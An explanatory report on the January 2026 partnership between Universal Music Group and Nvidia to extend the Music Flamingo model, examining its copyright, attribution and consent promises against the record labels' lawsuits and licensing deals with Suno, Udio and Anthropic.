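# Copyright, Attribution and Artist Consent in the UMG–Nvidia Music AI Partnership

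## What UMG and Nvidia announced in January 2026

Universal Music Group (UMG) is the world's largest record company, and Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips. On 6 January 2026 the two companies announced a partnership to develop what they called "responsible AI" for discovering, creating and engaging with music. They plan to extend Music Flamingo, an Nvidia model that answers questions about recordings in text, using UMG's catalogue of millions of tracks. They also promised to protect artists' work, ensure attribution, respect copyright and involve artists in designing new tools. UMG described the collaboration as the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Partners With Nvidia on AI Music Creation, Discovery* (2026).

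UMG earns money mainly by signing recording artists, among them Taylor Swift, Drake and The Weeknd, and by running a music publisher, which represents songwriters. In its results for 2025, Universal Music Group (2026) reported revenue of about €12.5 billion, of which recorded music brought in €9.5 billion and publishing €2.3 billion. Nvidia is far larger. On the day of the announcement it was the most valuable company in the world, at about $4.56 trillion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s latest major AI partnership arrives via tech giant NVIDIA*. Besides selling chips, it employs researchers who build AI models, and some of them developed Music Flamingo with colleagues at the University of Maryland. A research group inside UMG, the Music & Advanced Machine Learning Lab, had already trained its own models on Nvidia's infrastructure before the announcement.

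### The press release, part by part

Universal Music Group (2026) began its press release by announcing that it and Nvidia will carry out joint research and development towards "shared objectives of advancing human music creation and rightsholder compensation". A rightsholder is whoever controls a copyright, often a company rather than the artist who made the work.

The announcement covers music discovery in the most detail. Streaming services mostly let people search by name or browse by labels such as genre and mood, and they recommend songs partly based on what other people played. Music Flamingo can process full tracks up to 15 minutes long and identify their harmony, structure, timbre, lyrics and cultural context. A service could use that information to offer songs by what UMG called "emotional narrative and cultural resonance". Richard Kerris, who runs Nvidia's media business, described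 a catalogue that listeners could explore "like an intelligent universe".

The companies describe this work as "extending" Music Flamingo, which could mean two different things. Engineers could train the model further on UMG's recordings, making those recordings training data, the material a model learns from. Or they could leave the model unchanged, run it on the catalogue and store the descriptions it produces in a search index. Kerris's phrase about extending the model "with UMG's unmatched catalog" perhaps suggests further training, but it fits either reading, and neither company explained which it meant.

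The companies gave less detail about fan engagement, and UMG named no product or date. The same technology is supposed to give artists tools to "analyze, describe, and share their music" and to help lesser-known artists find the listeners most likely to become devoted fans.

The companies will set up an artist incubator for music creation, where artists, songwriters and producers will "co-design and test" AI tools and try them in their ordinary work. UMG called the incubator a "direct antidote" to "AI slop", a common term for low-quality, mass-produced AI content. The companies did not say in the announcement how many artists will take part, how they will choose them or whether they will pay them for their time.

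UMG also announced "creative laboratories", which will gather input from artists, songwriters, labels and publishers and draw on Abbey Road Studios in London and Capitol Studios in Los Angeles. Music Business Worldwide understood the laboratories to be where the incubator's tools will be developed. That is a natural reading, though UMG described the incubator and the laboratories in separate passages and did not connect them.

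UMG will also use Nvidia's infrastructure to develop "responsibly trained AI-driven business and creative processes". This makes UMG a user of Nvidia's technology as well as a supplier of music, so either company could be paying the other. The companies did not state who pays whom, or for what.

### Two copyrights and the licences that cover them

To assess the promises to respect copyright and compensate rightsholders, readers need to know that a recorded song normally carries two copyrights. One covers the sound recording, often called the master, which is a particular studio performance. The other covers the composition, meaning the melody and lyrics. If a songwriter writes a ballad and two singers record it for different labels, there are two masters but one composition. Anyone who wants to copy the second singer's recording needs permission from that singer's label for the master and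 from whoever holds the rights to the composition.

A record label usually controls the master because artists commonly sign it over in their recording contracts, although some artists keep it. Songwriters usually control the composition together with a music publisher. UMG holds more than three million recordings and four million compositions, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026).

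UMG's recording and composition rights do not cover all the same songs. Its publishing arm collects money for some of UMG's own recording artists, but also for songwriters who never record and for others attached to rival labels, according to Morningstar's investor profile *Universal Music Group NV*. UMG artists also record songs that other publishers control. UMG therefore cannot give permission for both copyrights in every track it releases. This matters for the Nvidia partnership because UMG described its contribution as a catalogue of "tracks", which are recordings, but listed lyrics, which are part of the composition, among the things that Music Flamingo captures.

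A licence is permission from a rightsholder to use a work for stated purposes, usually for payment. A streaming service that pays for the right to play a song to its subscribers does not also gain the right to train a model on it. Licences can set detailed permissions. Under UMG's August 2026 agreement with Hook, an app for remixing short clips of songs, users may remix recordings from UMG's catalogue, and artists and rightsholders can set permissions song by song and feature by feature, ArtistDirect reported. Hook does not generate new songs. Such licences also appeal to labels commercially because they turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers, as Angelo (2026) observed in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*.

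A licence from a label doesn't necessarily mean the artist has agreed. The rightsholder grants the licence, and whether it must ask the artist first depends mostly on their contract. Under an opt-in rule, a company may use an artist's work only if the artist agrees beforehand. This gives artists a say that copyright alone may not give them once they have signed their masters over to a label.

### What the companies promised and what they left out

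UMG and Nvidia did not make all their promises in the same terms. Some are undertakings to try, and some are statements about results.

| Subject | Wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Protection and attribution, in the joint text | The companies will "pursue new approaches to leverage AI" for both | An effort, with no promised result |
| Protection and attribution, in Kerris's statement | "safeguards that protect artists' work, ensure attribution, and respect copyright" | A result, with no safeguard described |
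| Copyright, in the statement by UMG's chief executive, Sir Lucian Grainge | "protecting and respecting copyright and human creativity" | A principle to accompany the joint work |
| Payment | "rightsholder compensation" | A shared objective of the research |
| Artists' part | Co-design, testing, "comprehensive input" and "in-depth feedback" | Advice, with no stated power to refuse |

Kerris's statement is much more confident about attribution than the joint text. The joint text is probably the better guide to where things stood in January, because the companies would have little need to pursue new approaches if they could already ensure attribution. Neither company defined the term. Attribution of "music-based content" might mean crediting a known recording correctly, which mostly requires good records. It might also mean working out which songs influenced an AI system's output, which is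 a much harder technical problem.

A company can promise to "respect copyright" without committing to license the music it trains on. Some AI developers argue that the law already allows them to train models on copyrighted music without a licence. A company that holds this view could make the promise in good faith and still train on songs without asking anyone.

The promise about payment refers to rightsholders, and money that UMG receives as a rightsholder reaches artists and songwriters only through their contracts with the company. UMG reported that its artist costs, across recorded music and publishing, were 46.7% of revenue in 2025. That figure is an average over the whole business, so no individual artist could work out their share from it, and the companies did not say whether income from AI would follow the same pattern.

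Artists have a limited role in the partnership. Those who join the incubator to co-design tools may well change them a good deal, but UMG and Nvidia gave them no veto over what the tools are trained on. The announcement describes no role for artists outside the incubator beyond giving whatever feedback Nvidia seeks from them.

The release does not contain the word "consent" or any spelling or form of "licence". It uses "responsible" and related words seven times without defining them. The closest thing to a definition came two days later, when Grainge attacked "irresponsible business models" that devalue artists in his New Year memo to staff, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI music, superfans in 2026 memo* (2026). UMG and Nvidia gave no fee, duration or rule for sharing royalties. They did not provide for an outside audit, describe a method of attribution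 or mention the songs on which Nvidia had trained Music Flamingo.

The trade press did not supply these missing details. Music Week's *UMG teams with tech giant Nvidia on responsible AI for music* repeated the terms much as UMG had written them, and Music Business Worldwide noted that the companies had disclosed no technical details of how they would protect artists' work.

Some of these omissions may mean little, since companies often leave prices and royalty terms out of their announcements. The contract between UMG and Nvidia may cover several of these points. In September 2026, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a deal with ElevenLabs, which develops AI voice and music models and had received investment from Nvidia a year earlier. UMG again disclosed no fee or royalty rule and did not use the word "consent", but it called the deal a "multi-year licensing agreement" and described a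 platform built on "licensed music" from "participating artists".

UMG, then, is willing to announce a licence when it has granted one, and to indicate that artists can choose whether to take part. The Nvidia release doesn't mention money, which looks like ordinary discretion, but the lack of any mention of a licence is harder to explain as habit. Most likely, the companies were announcing a research collaboration whose products did not yet exist, and they either had not agreed a licence for particular uses or saw no need to mention one. The published wording does not establish that UMG has licensed its catalogue to Nvidia for training.

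### Models that describe music and models that generate it

Part of the reason may be the kind of model involved. Music Flamingo is an audio-language model, which takes in sound and answers in text. In *Music Flamingo*, Ghosh, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave examples of the descriptions they wanted it to learn to write. One, for a 1980s pop-rock track, gives the key as B minor and the tempo as around 120 beats per minute, names the guitars, synthesizers and drums, and describes the story in the lyrics. A generative music model instead produces new audio, typically from a written request. The best-known examples come from Suno and Udio, and ElevenLabs also sells one.

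The difference between generating music and describing it matters because a generated song can sound like the songs the model learned from and compete with them. A paragraph about a song's chords and mood doesn't replace hearing it, so a model that describes music poses less risk to a label. It still poses some risk if it can transcribe lyrics, a skill UMG advertised in Music Flamingo, because a full transcription reproduces part of the composition word for word.

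Both kinds of model learn from large numbers of recordings, which developers have to obtain whatever the finished model produces. A generative model learns to connect words with sounds, so its developers need recordings paired with written descriptions, and good descriptions are scarce. Ghosh and colleagues noted that better captions help to train generative models for this reason. A model that can describe millions of songs in detail could therefore supply the text for training another that imitates them. UMG and Nvidia did not announce any such plan, and Music Flamingo's ability to write these descriptions is not evidence that they have one.

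The partnership also goes beyond describing music, with an incubator to develop tools for making it. *Model Musician* (Dinh, 2026), an article for the University of Maryland, presented Music Flamingo as central to a partnership that could transform how music is created and discovered. The companies have not specified which models the tools will use or whether those models will generate audio. If they generate audio, UMG and Nvidia will face the same disputes as Suno and Udio.

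Whether UMG and Nvidia keep their promise to respect copyright depends on which songs Music Flamingo was trained on and on what terms, if any, its developers obtained them. Their promise of attribution depends on whether anyone can trace an AI system's output to particular pieces of music. The promises on compensation and the artists' role require someone to decide who must consent before a company uses a song and who gets paid. That certainly includes the label and the publisher, and perhaps also the singer, the songwriter and the session musician, who is hired for the recording and owns no part of the master.

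## Record labels' move from lawsuits to licences

When UMG announced its partnership with Nvidia, it had settled a copyright lawsuit against one AI music company ten weeks earlier and was still suing another. Labels were reportedly discussing AI licences in the month they sued Suno and Udio, and they kept filing lawsuits after they began to settle. These dates only partly support the view of some journalists that the record industry changed direction in this period. For example, Warner Music's settlement with Suno signalled "a shift in strategy from confrontation to collaboration", according to eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno*.

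### The lawsuits of June 2024

On 24 June 2024, labels from the three largest record companies, UMG, Sony Music and Warner Music ("the majors"), sued Suno in a federal court in Massachusetts and Udio in another in New York. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, coordinated the cases and accused both companies of "mass infringement" of sound recordings (RIAA, 2024). The labels asked the courts to declare that Suno and Udio had infringed their copyrights, forbid further infringement and award damages, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms*.

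The accusation is based on the first step in training a model, when developers copy each recording onto their own computers. Udio later conceded that its training recordings "presumably included" some owned by the labels. Both companies rely on fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission.

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, responded that the company had tried to explain its technology to the labels, but that the labels had been unwilling to have a good-faith discussion, according to AP's *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement* (2024). The RIAA's chairman, Mitch Glazier, however, said labels were "already partnering and collaborating with responsible developers" in the announcement reproduced in antiMusic's *Record Companies Bring Landmark Cases for Responsible AI*.

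A Financial Times report from the same month lends some support to Glazier's account. According to an article by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the newspaper reported that all three majors were in talks with YouTube to license their catalogues for AI training, possibly for large lump sums. If the report was right, the majors were objecting to training they had not been paid for when they sued, rather than to AI training as such.

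### What UMG obtained from Udio

UMG settled with Udio on 29 October 2025 and dropped its claims. The lawsuit had concerned only sound recordings, but UMG also licensed compositions from its publishing arm. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that Udio had agreed to build a new subscription service, planned for 2026, with models trained on "authorized and licensed music". Users would be able to create works such as remixes and mashups. Music Connection reported that UMG's artists and songwriters would be able to opt in, and that those who did would be paid for both the training and the model's output.

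The settlement also changed Udio's existing product. Udio agreed to add filters and audio fingerprinting, which identifies a known recording by matching compact features of its sound. It also put its users' songs inside a "walled garden", where subscribers could play them but no longer download them, put them on streaming services or use them in their own videos. Many were furious, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). For UMG, this restriction may be worth as much as the fee, because a song that cannot leave Udio cannot compete with UMG's releases on Spotify.

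UMG described the settlement as "compensatory" and did not disclose the sum, but its accounts allow a rough guess. In the last quarter of 2025, it received a "compensatory payment" under a licensing agreement with an unnamed AI music platform, which the date and wording suggest was Udio. UMG included the payment in a line of revenue that grew by €54 million from a year earlier, or by about €86 million if one-off legal settlements are excluded from the earlier figure. UMG attributed that growth to live events as well as the payment, so the payment was probably in the tens of millions of euros at most, unless other income in the same line fell sharply. The accounts also include €45 million from a "confidential legal matter", but this appears to be separate because UMG booked it under digital revenue.

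By June 2026, the musicians' union had sued both UMG and Warner over how much of their AI settlement money musicians should receive, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

### What Warner obtained from Suno

On 19 November 2025, Warner followed UMG in settling with Udio, and its agreement likewise covers recordings and compositions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Later that month Warner also settled with Suno, which UMG and Sony were still suing. Suno had just raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion.

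Warner dropped its lawsuit, and Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* set out the other terms. Users of the free service would be able to play and share their songs but not download them. Paying users would get a monthly allowance of downloads and could buy more. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listing service, from Warner.

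These limits are much looser than Udio's. A paying Suno user can still download a finished song and release it, so Warner accepted a kind of competition that UMG had insisted on preventing at Udio. This may be one reason UMG has not settled with Suno on similar terms, though neither company has published what it offered the other.

Neither Warner nor Suno disclosed a price. A few months later, Warner's finance chief, Armin Zerza, told investors that Suno's payments vary with how much people use the service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*. Warner therefore gains when Suno grows, and it expected the income to become "material" in its financial year beginning in October 2026. Suno had more than two million paying subscribers by September, and Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said that artists and songwriters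 would share in the revenue, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026).

Warner and Suno promised artists "full control" over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs. The promise did not cover sound recordings or training, so Suno could perhaps still train a model on the records of a singer who opts out. Complete Music Update's *Warner Music boss outlines AI strategy of “legislate, litigate and license”* (2025) had pointed out a similar gap in a blog post that Kyncl published the week before, and doubted that the post would placate creators.

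### Deals that did not settle a lawsuit

UMG also made agreements that did not arise from lawsuits. Within a day of the Udio settlement, it announced an alliance with Stability AI, a developer of generative models, the law firm Manatt noted in *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. The two companies plan to develop tools for professional musicians. UMG then signed deals to develop AI tools with KLAY, an AI music platform, in November and with Splice, which provides music-making software, in December, Music Business Worldwide reported.

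UMG was plainly willing to do business with AI developers before it settled with Udio. Its announcement of the settlement listed KLAY, YouTube, TikTok, Meta and four other companies as parties to earlier "AI-related agreements". UMG did not say what those agreements allowed, and some may have little to do with training.

Warner moved at a similar pace. It announced agreements with KLAY and Stability AI in the same week as its Udio settlement, according to Music In Africa's *Warner Music Group reports record quarterly revenue in fiscal Q4 2025*. By September 2026 Kyncl also counted Spotify among the partners preparing paid AI features that would let fans remix songs. Unlike Suno and Udio, Spotify already pays the labels for streaming, so both sides can add remixing to an existing relationship and charge subscribers more for it.

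The Nvidia partnership followed in January 2026, and the companies presented it as joint research. UMG did not say it was dropping a legal claim, and it announced no payment for past copying. The companies also announced no limits like those on Udio's downloads, which is unsurprising because they had no finished product.

Nvidia's business also differs from those of the other partners. Suno and Udio sell subscriptions to tools for making songs, and a label can ask for a share of each subscription. Nvidia sells chips and can profit whether or not its customers have licensed their music. When it partnered with UMG, Nvidia also owned part of Suno, which UMG was suing for copyright infringement. Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, had taken part in Suno's $250 million fundraising in November 2025, less than two months earlier.

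Nvidia's investment in Suno makes it harder to treat the partnership as evidence that Nvidia has taken the labels' side on licensing. Grainge praised Nvidia's "commitment to responsible AI principles", yet Nvidia funded a company that had trained on the labels' music without permission. However, venture arms invest widely, and a small stake does not give Nvidia control over how Suno trains its models.

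### The lawsuits that followed

Three weeks after the Nvidia announcement, publishers including UMG's Universal Music Corp. filed a new lawsuit against Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude. They accused it of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated lyrics for training. They had been unable to add that claim to an earlier case over lyrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). UMG first sued Anthropic in 2023, before the majors sued Suno or Udio.

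The publishing arms of the other two majors, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, also sued Anthropic, filing in California with 33 other publishers on 28 August 2026 (CADE Project, *Music publishers sue Anthropic over use of copyrighted lyrics in AI training*). They alleged that Anthropic had pirated lyrics and sheet music by hundreds of artists, including the Beatles and Michael Jackson (Claims Journal, *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training*, 2026). BMG, a smaller music company, sued Anthropic in 2026 too, over 493 copyrights (Brittain, *BMG Sues Anthropic for Using Bruno Mars, Rolling Stones Lyrics*, 2026).

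These cases concern compositions, while the majors' cases against Suno and Udio concern recordings. In both groups, the companies that sue also grant licences. In their complaint, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic*, Sony and Warner Chappell say they have granted licences to AI companies. Warner Chappell filed the complaint nine months after Warner settled with Suno.

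Sony has settled with neither Suno nor Udio. It sued Udio over 333 recordings and later asked to add 30,442 more. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused in June 2026 because the change would have disrupted a case close to the end of document discovery, according to MLex's *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026). On 20 July, Sony filed a second lawsuit in New York over 30,117 recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings* reported that Sony had found them by inspecting Udio's training data with audio fingerprinting. Sony says these are only a small part of what Udio copied. It also accuses Udio of "stream ripping", which means bypassing YouTube's technical protections to download the audio. Hellerstein had allowed a similar claim to proceed in the first case.

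By then Udio had licences from UMG, Warner and several independent rightsholders. Sony argued that this "belated embrace of licensing" underscored how unlawful Udio's earlier copying had been. Other AI developers will have noticed that taking a licence from one label gives the next label an argument that they needed one all along. Nvidia could have had this in mind when it agreed to an announcement without the word "licence", although nothing the companies have published confirms that.

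UMG and Sony took much the same steps against Suno. Their first case covers 560 recordings. When they tried to add about 61,000 more, the judge said these belonged in a parallel case, so they filed one over 60,202 recordings on 18 September 2026, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube and pleaded fair use and copyright misuse, a defence that accuses an owner of abusing its copyright to restrict competition.

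The second case also shows that a licence from one major label settles little. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Suno had just released its v6 models, which it presented as made in partnership with the music industry. UMG and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). No court has ruled on that claim. Suno and Warner call the models licensed, the other two majors disagree, and listeners have no way to check.

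Owners of individual artists' rights have sued too. In early November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate and other holders of his rights sued Suno in California for copyright infringement and for using his name, image and likeness (Henderson, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, 2026). They rely partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars unauthorised imitation of a person's voice, according to So's *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (2026). Eminem's publisher sued Suno separately (The Express Tribune, *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno*, 2026). Together the plaintiffs want hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*. The claims about Presley's voice raise a problem that a label's licence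 for recordings would not solve, because a model can imitate a singer without reproducing a particular record.

Two smaller music companies, Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music, are also suing Suno, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). The songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have proposed a class action against Suno, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

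None of the main cases is likely to end soon. In the lyrics dispute with Anthropic, the judge suggested on 21 October 2026 that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. On 30 October she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. The same day, Suno asked the court to pause the newer of its two cases with UMG and Sony until there is a fair use ruling in the older one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

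| Case | Filed | Latest reported step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMG and Sony against Suno, first case | June 2024 | Judge set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for requests to decide the case without a trial | PayAuthors |
| UMG and Sony against Suno, second case | September 2026 | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October 2026 | PayAuthors |
| Sony against Udio, first case | June 2024 | Judge refused to add recordings on 29 June 2026 | MLex |
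| Sony against Udio, second case | July 2026 | Sony filed its complaint | Music Business Worldwide |
| Publishers against Anthropic over lyrics | 2023, with a second case in January 2026 | Judge heard fair use arguments in October 2026 | Law360 |
| Sony Music Publishing, Warner Chappell and others against Anthropic | August 2026 | Publishers filed their complaint | CADE Project |
| Presley's rights owners and Eminem's publisher against Suno | November 2026 | Both filed their complaints | Law360 |

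### A change of policy, or pressure to buy licences

The labels may have changed their minds about AI music between 2024 and 2025, or they may have wanted to sell licences from the start and sued companies that had trained on their music without one. The difference matters when judging UMG's promises, because if the courts rule that training needs no licence, a label that has come to value AI might still work with developers, while one that sued to obtain payment might have much less to bargain with.

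In 2023, UMG asked streaming services to block AI developers from downloading its recordings and to refuse to distribute AI-generated music, according to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*. Two years later, it was helping Udio build a music generator. The 2023 requests are the best evidence that UMG changed its mind, but they were a response to imitations of its artists, and a company can oppose unlicensed imitations while being willing to license other uses.

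In November 2023, however, seven months before the majors sued Suno and Udio, Warner's Robert Kyncl praised YouTube for an AI voice experiment that involved several Warner artists. He wished that file-sharing companies had come to the labels with such an offer in the early 2000s, according to Radio X's *Robert Kyncl Lays Out WMG's Three-Pronged Approach to AI* (2023). Music Business Worldwide's *WMG is ‘like Marvel for music’ and 4 other things we learned* reported that, in a later interview, he said Warner's strategy was to license, legislate and litigate, "in that order preferably". The law firm Venable (2026) saw the same order emerging across the industry, with lawsuits reserved for cases where "markets cannot be built on consent".

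Lawsuits are a powerful way to obtain licences because the potential damages are so large. Sony is asking for up to $150,000 for each recording it says Udio infringed, or about $4.5 billion in its second case. At the same rate, the 560 recordings in the first Suno case would be worth at most $84 million. The 60,202 in the second would be worth up to about $9 billion, more than three times what investors thought Suno was worth in November 2025. The labels may never collect anything close to the maximum, since courts often award far less, but even a modest chance of such a judgment gives a company a strong reason to settle.

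The labels' basic position seems not to have changed much. In 2024 they wanted AI companies to pay for training, and in 2026 they are suing companies that don't. The kind of product they will license has changed, however. UMG called its Udio agreements "industry-first", and Warner went further by licensing a service whose users can download their songs. The majors disagree on how far to go, so it is a little misleading to speak of a single shift by "the industry". Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal* noted that Kyncl defended the deal with the words "you embrace it" while UMG and Sony continued to litigate.

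Letters and emails from before June 2024 would be the most useful further evidence of whether the labels changed their policy. If Suno or Udio offered to pay for a licence and the labels refused to license a song generator at any price, the later settlements were a real change of policy. If the labels asked for payment and the companies refused, the lawsuits look like a way to obtain that payment. Shulman's and Glazier's public statements can't settle this, since each had a reason to blame the other side. The copyright misuse defence may make some of the correspondence public, because Suno and Udio will want to show how the labels behaved in negotiations.

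The contracts would also help show whether suing got UMG a better price. UMG had no lawsuit to settle when it signed Stability AI and KLAY. If they pay about as much as Udio for similar rights, then suing Udio gained UMG little beyond compensation for past use of its music. If they pay much less, the threat of damages probably raised Udio's price. UMG has published none of these figures.

A ruling for Suno on fair use would be the hardest test of whether licensing depends on the threat of lawsuits. Licensing could continue without that threat, since AI companies might still pay for artists' voices, cleaner recordings or the labels' help in promoting a product. If they stopped paying as soon as their contracts allowed, it would be fair to conclude that they had mainly been buying protection from being sued. Requests for a decision in the first Suno case are due as late as June 2027, so UMG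 and Nvidia may have to settle the terms of their own products before they know the outcome.

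## Why UMG and Nvidia call the partnership responsible

Sir Lucian Grainge set out much of the case for UMG's partnership with Nvidia in two memos to UMG's staff, one in October 2025 and one in the week of the announcement. The companies have not published a full defence of it. Grainge thinks AI will change music whether or not record companies take part, so a company that controls a lot of music should take part and set conditions. The partners and the paper "Music Flamingo" also argue that musicians who test AI tools will improve them, and that a model that can analyse songs can lead listeners to artists they would otherwise miss.

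### Grainge's memo of October 2025

Grainge sent the first memo on 13 October 2025, about two weeks before UMG settled with Udio. He told staff that UMG was "very actively engaged with nearly a dozen different companies" on new AI products and services, but did not list them, according to the full text in Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*. The number is believable because UMG announced five AI deals over the next twelve weeks, although one was with KLAY, which Grainge had already counted as a partner in the memo.

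Grainge also wrote in the memo that UMG would only consider products based on models that are "trained responsibly", and he praised partners whose products offer "accurate attribution" and pay artists. His firmest condition was that UMG will not license a model that uses an artist's voice, or one that generates new songs incorporating the artist's existing songs, unless the artist consents.

Castle welcomed this pledge in *Sir Lucian Grainge Just Drew the Brightest Line Yet on AI* as a licensing policy that also gives UMG leverage in negotiations. An AI company that wants a famous singer's voice now has to satisfy the singer as well as the label. Complete Music Update (2025) was less impressed and inferred from the pledge that UMG would not ask artists about other AI uses of their music, which might include a model that only describes songs.

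Grainge did not explain what "trained responsibly" means, but elsewhere in the memo he attacked AI companies that want governments to allow training "without owner consent or compensation", and said UMG believes such training is illegal. He therefore seems to think responsible training requires at least the owner's permission and some payment. UMG could meet that standard without asking the singers, by licensing the recordings it owns.

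### AI slop as "platform pollution"

In the same memo, Grainge described AI slop on streaming services as "essentially platform pollution". His objection is partly about money. Streaming services generally divide a pool of royalties by each rightsholder's share of plays, so plays of mass-produced AI tracks reduce what everyone else receives. UMG has negotiated contracts under which services exclude purely AI-generated tracks from that calculation.

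Grainge told investors in autumn 2026 that more than 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks were reaching streaming platforms each day, up from about 10,000 in early 2025 (Schlinger, 2026, *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren*). He admitted that the number was rising faster than the protections against it.

It is less clear that AI tracks cost UMG much. In March 2026, UMG's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, said that genuine listening to AI music was less than 0.5% of the total and that UMG saw no sign of a material loss of revenue (Music Business Worldwide, *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more*, 2026). Nash added that the streaming service Deezer had identified 85% of plays of AI tracks as fraudulent and paid no royalties on those plays.

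Musicians in small genres may have more to fear. Grainge said that AI acts, not clearly labeled as such, had taken up to five of the top ten places in the blues album charts of some large streaming services. A blues guitarist could lose much of their audience this way while UMG's total revenue barely changed.

The Nvidia partnership would do little directly about the problem in the memo. Even if UMG's artists get better tools, other people can still upload as many AI tracks as before. When UMG calls the incubator an "antidote" to slop, it is describing the music it reasonably hopes its artists will make.

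### The argument for taking part

In his New Year memo, Grainge placed UMG between two positions he considered "equally flawed". Some people in the creative industries want nothing to do with AI, while others think they must accept whatever models appear, however unethical. He wrote that trying to smother a new technology is "futile" and that new technology, from the player piano to subscription streaming, has driven the growth of the music business for over a century. He also wanted UMG to have a seat "at the big table" because music is small compared with other industries that AI is changing, such as healthcare and finance, and could be overlooked in the discussion (Music Business Worldwide published this memo too).

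Recent events support the claim that UMG cannot stop AI music by refusing to work with AI companies. Suno has grown into a large business without a licence from UMG. Nvidia's researchers published Music Flamingo two months before the partnership, so UMG could not have prevented the model by turning Nvidia down.

Grainge's history is less convincing. Every format on his list was a new way to deliver music that people had made, which labels and publishers could charge for. A song generator can supply a substitute for that music. Labels will profit from generators in the same way only if developers need their permission, and UMG and Suno are arguing in court over whether they do.

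There is better evidence that a large rightsholder can set conditions as a partner. UMG persuaded Udio to stop its users from downloading songs and obtained the contract terms that keep AI slop out of royalty calculations. In the second quarter of 2026, it announced a framework with Spotify for a tool that will let fans make AI covers and remixes, using only songs by artists who have opted in.

Udio, though, badly wanted to end a lawsuit, and Spotify would struggle to keep its subscribers without UMG's artists. Nvidia has less to lose, since UMG had announced no legal claim against it and Nvidia can sell chips without a record label's help. UMG still has some bargaining power because it can withhold recordings, artists and studios that Nvidia would find hard to replace. Neither company has published a condition that UMG obtained by using that power.

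### Artists as testers

Grainge has said that AI is "a new instrument and not the next artist". The incubator follows from that idea, because people who play an instrument notice things its makers miss. For example, a producer who uses an AI tool in a real session would soon find out whether it can change a bass line without spoiling the vocal.

Music Flamingo's development gives this argument some support. The University of Maryland's *Music-Savvy AI Built at UMD* reports that musicians worked with the model after its main training to strengthen its musical reasoning, and that musicians preferred its interpretations of songs to those of earlier models. That comparison tested how well the models describe music, but the incubator is meant to produce tools for making it.

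Sreyan Ghosh, who led the research and was about to join Nvidia, said that anything his team builds "should be loved by the music creator family". Musicians might well love a tool trained on other people's recordings without permission. The incubator is therefore a good reason to expect the tools to be useful, but it would make them more responsible only if the artists had a say over training data and payment.

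### Leading listeners to human artists

The case for better discovery is more persuasive. At present, a streaming service may play Sabrina Carpenter after Taylor Swift because many people like both. This works badly for a new singer because a handful of plays provides little information about who likes their music.

Music Flamingo works from the recording itself, so it could describe a song on the day of its release. In one of the researchers' examples, the model gave the tempo of Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia" as 125 beats per minute and its key as F major, and described her voice as "bright and breathy" and the lyrics as a story of rescue and transformation. A streaming service could compare that description with millions of others and suggest an unknown singer with a similar voice and theme. Ghosh thought new artists could also use the model themselves to reach the people most likely to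 become fans.

UMG has evidence that listeners would like something of this kind. It surveyed 28,000 people in 13 countries, and 35% of those open to AI in music were interested in personalised playlists or other customisation, slightly more than were interested in any other use. Music Business Worldwide reported that only 11% of the music streamers in the survey were interested in AI artists, while 69% were not. The results call for some caution because UMG commissioned the survey and used it to reassure investors, but the gap is large.

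Better discovery would not necessarily favour human artists, however. A model that analyses recordings can describe an AI-generated song as easily as a human one. Unless a service can detect and exclude AI songs, more accurate matching might also lead listeners to slop. Ghosh's team was still "brainstorming" ways to detect AI-generated music when the University of Maryland published its article.

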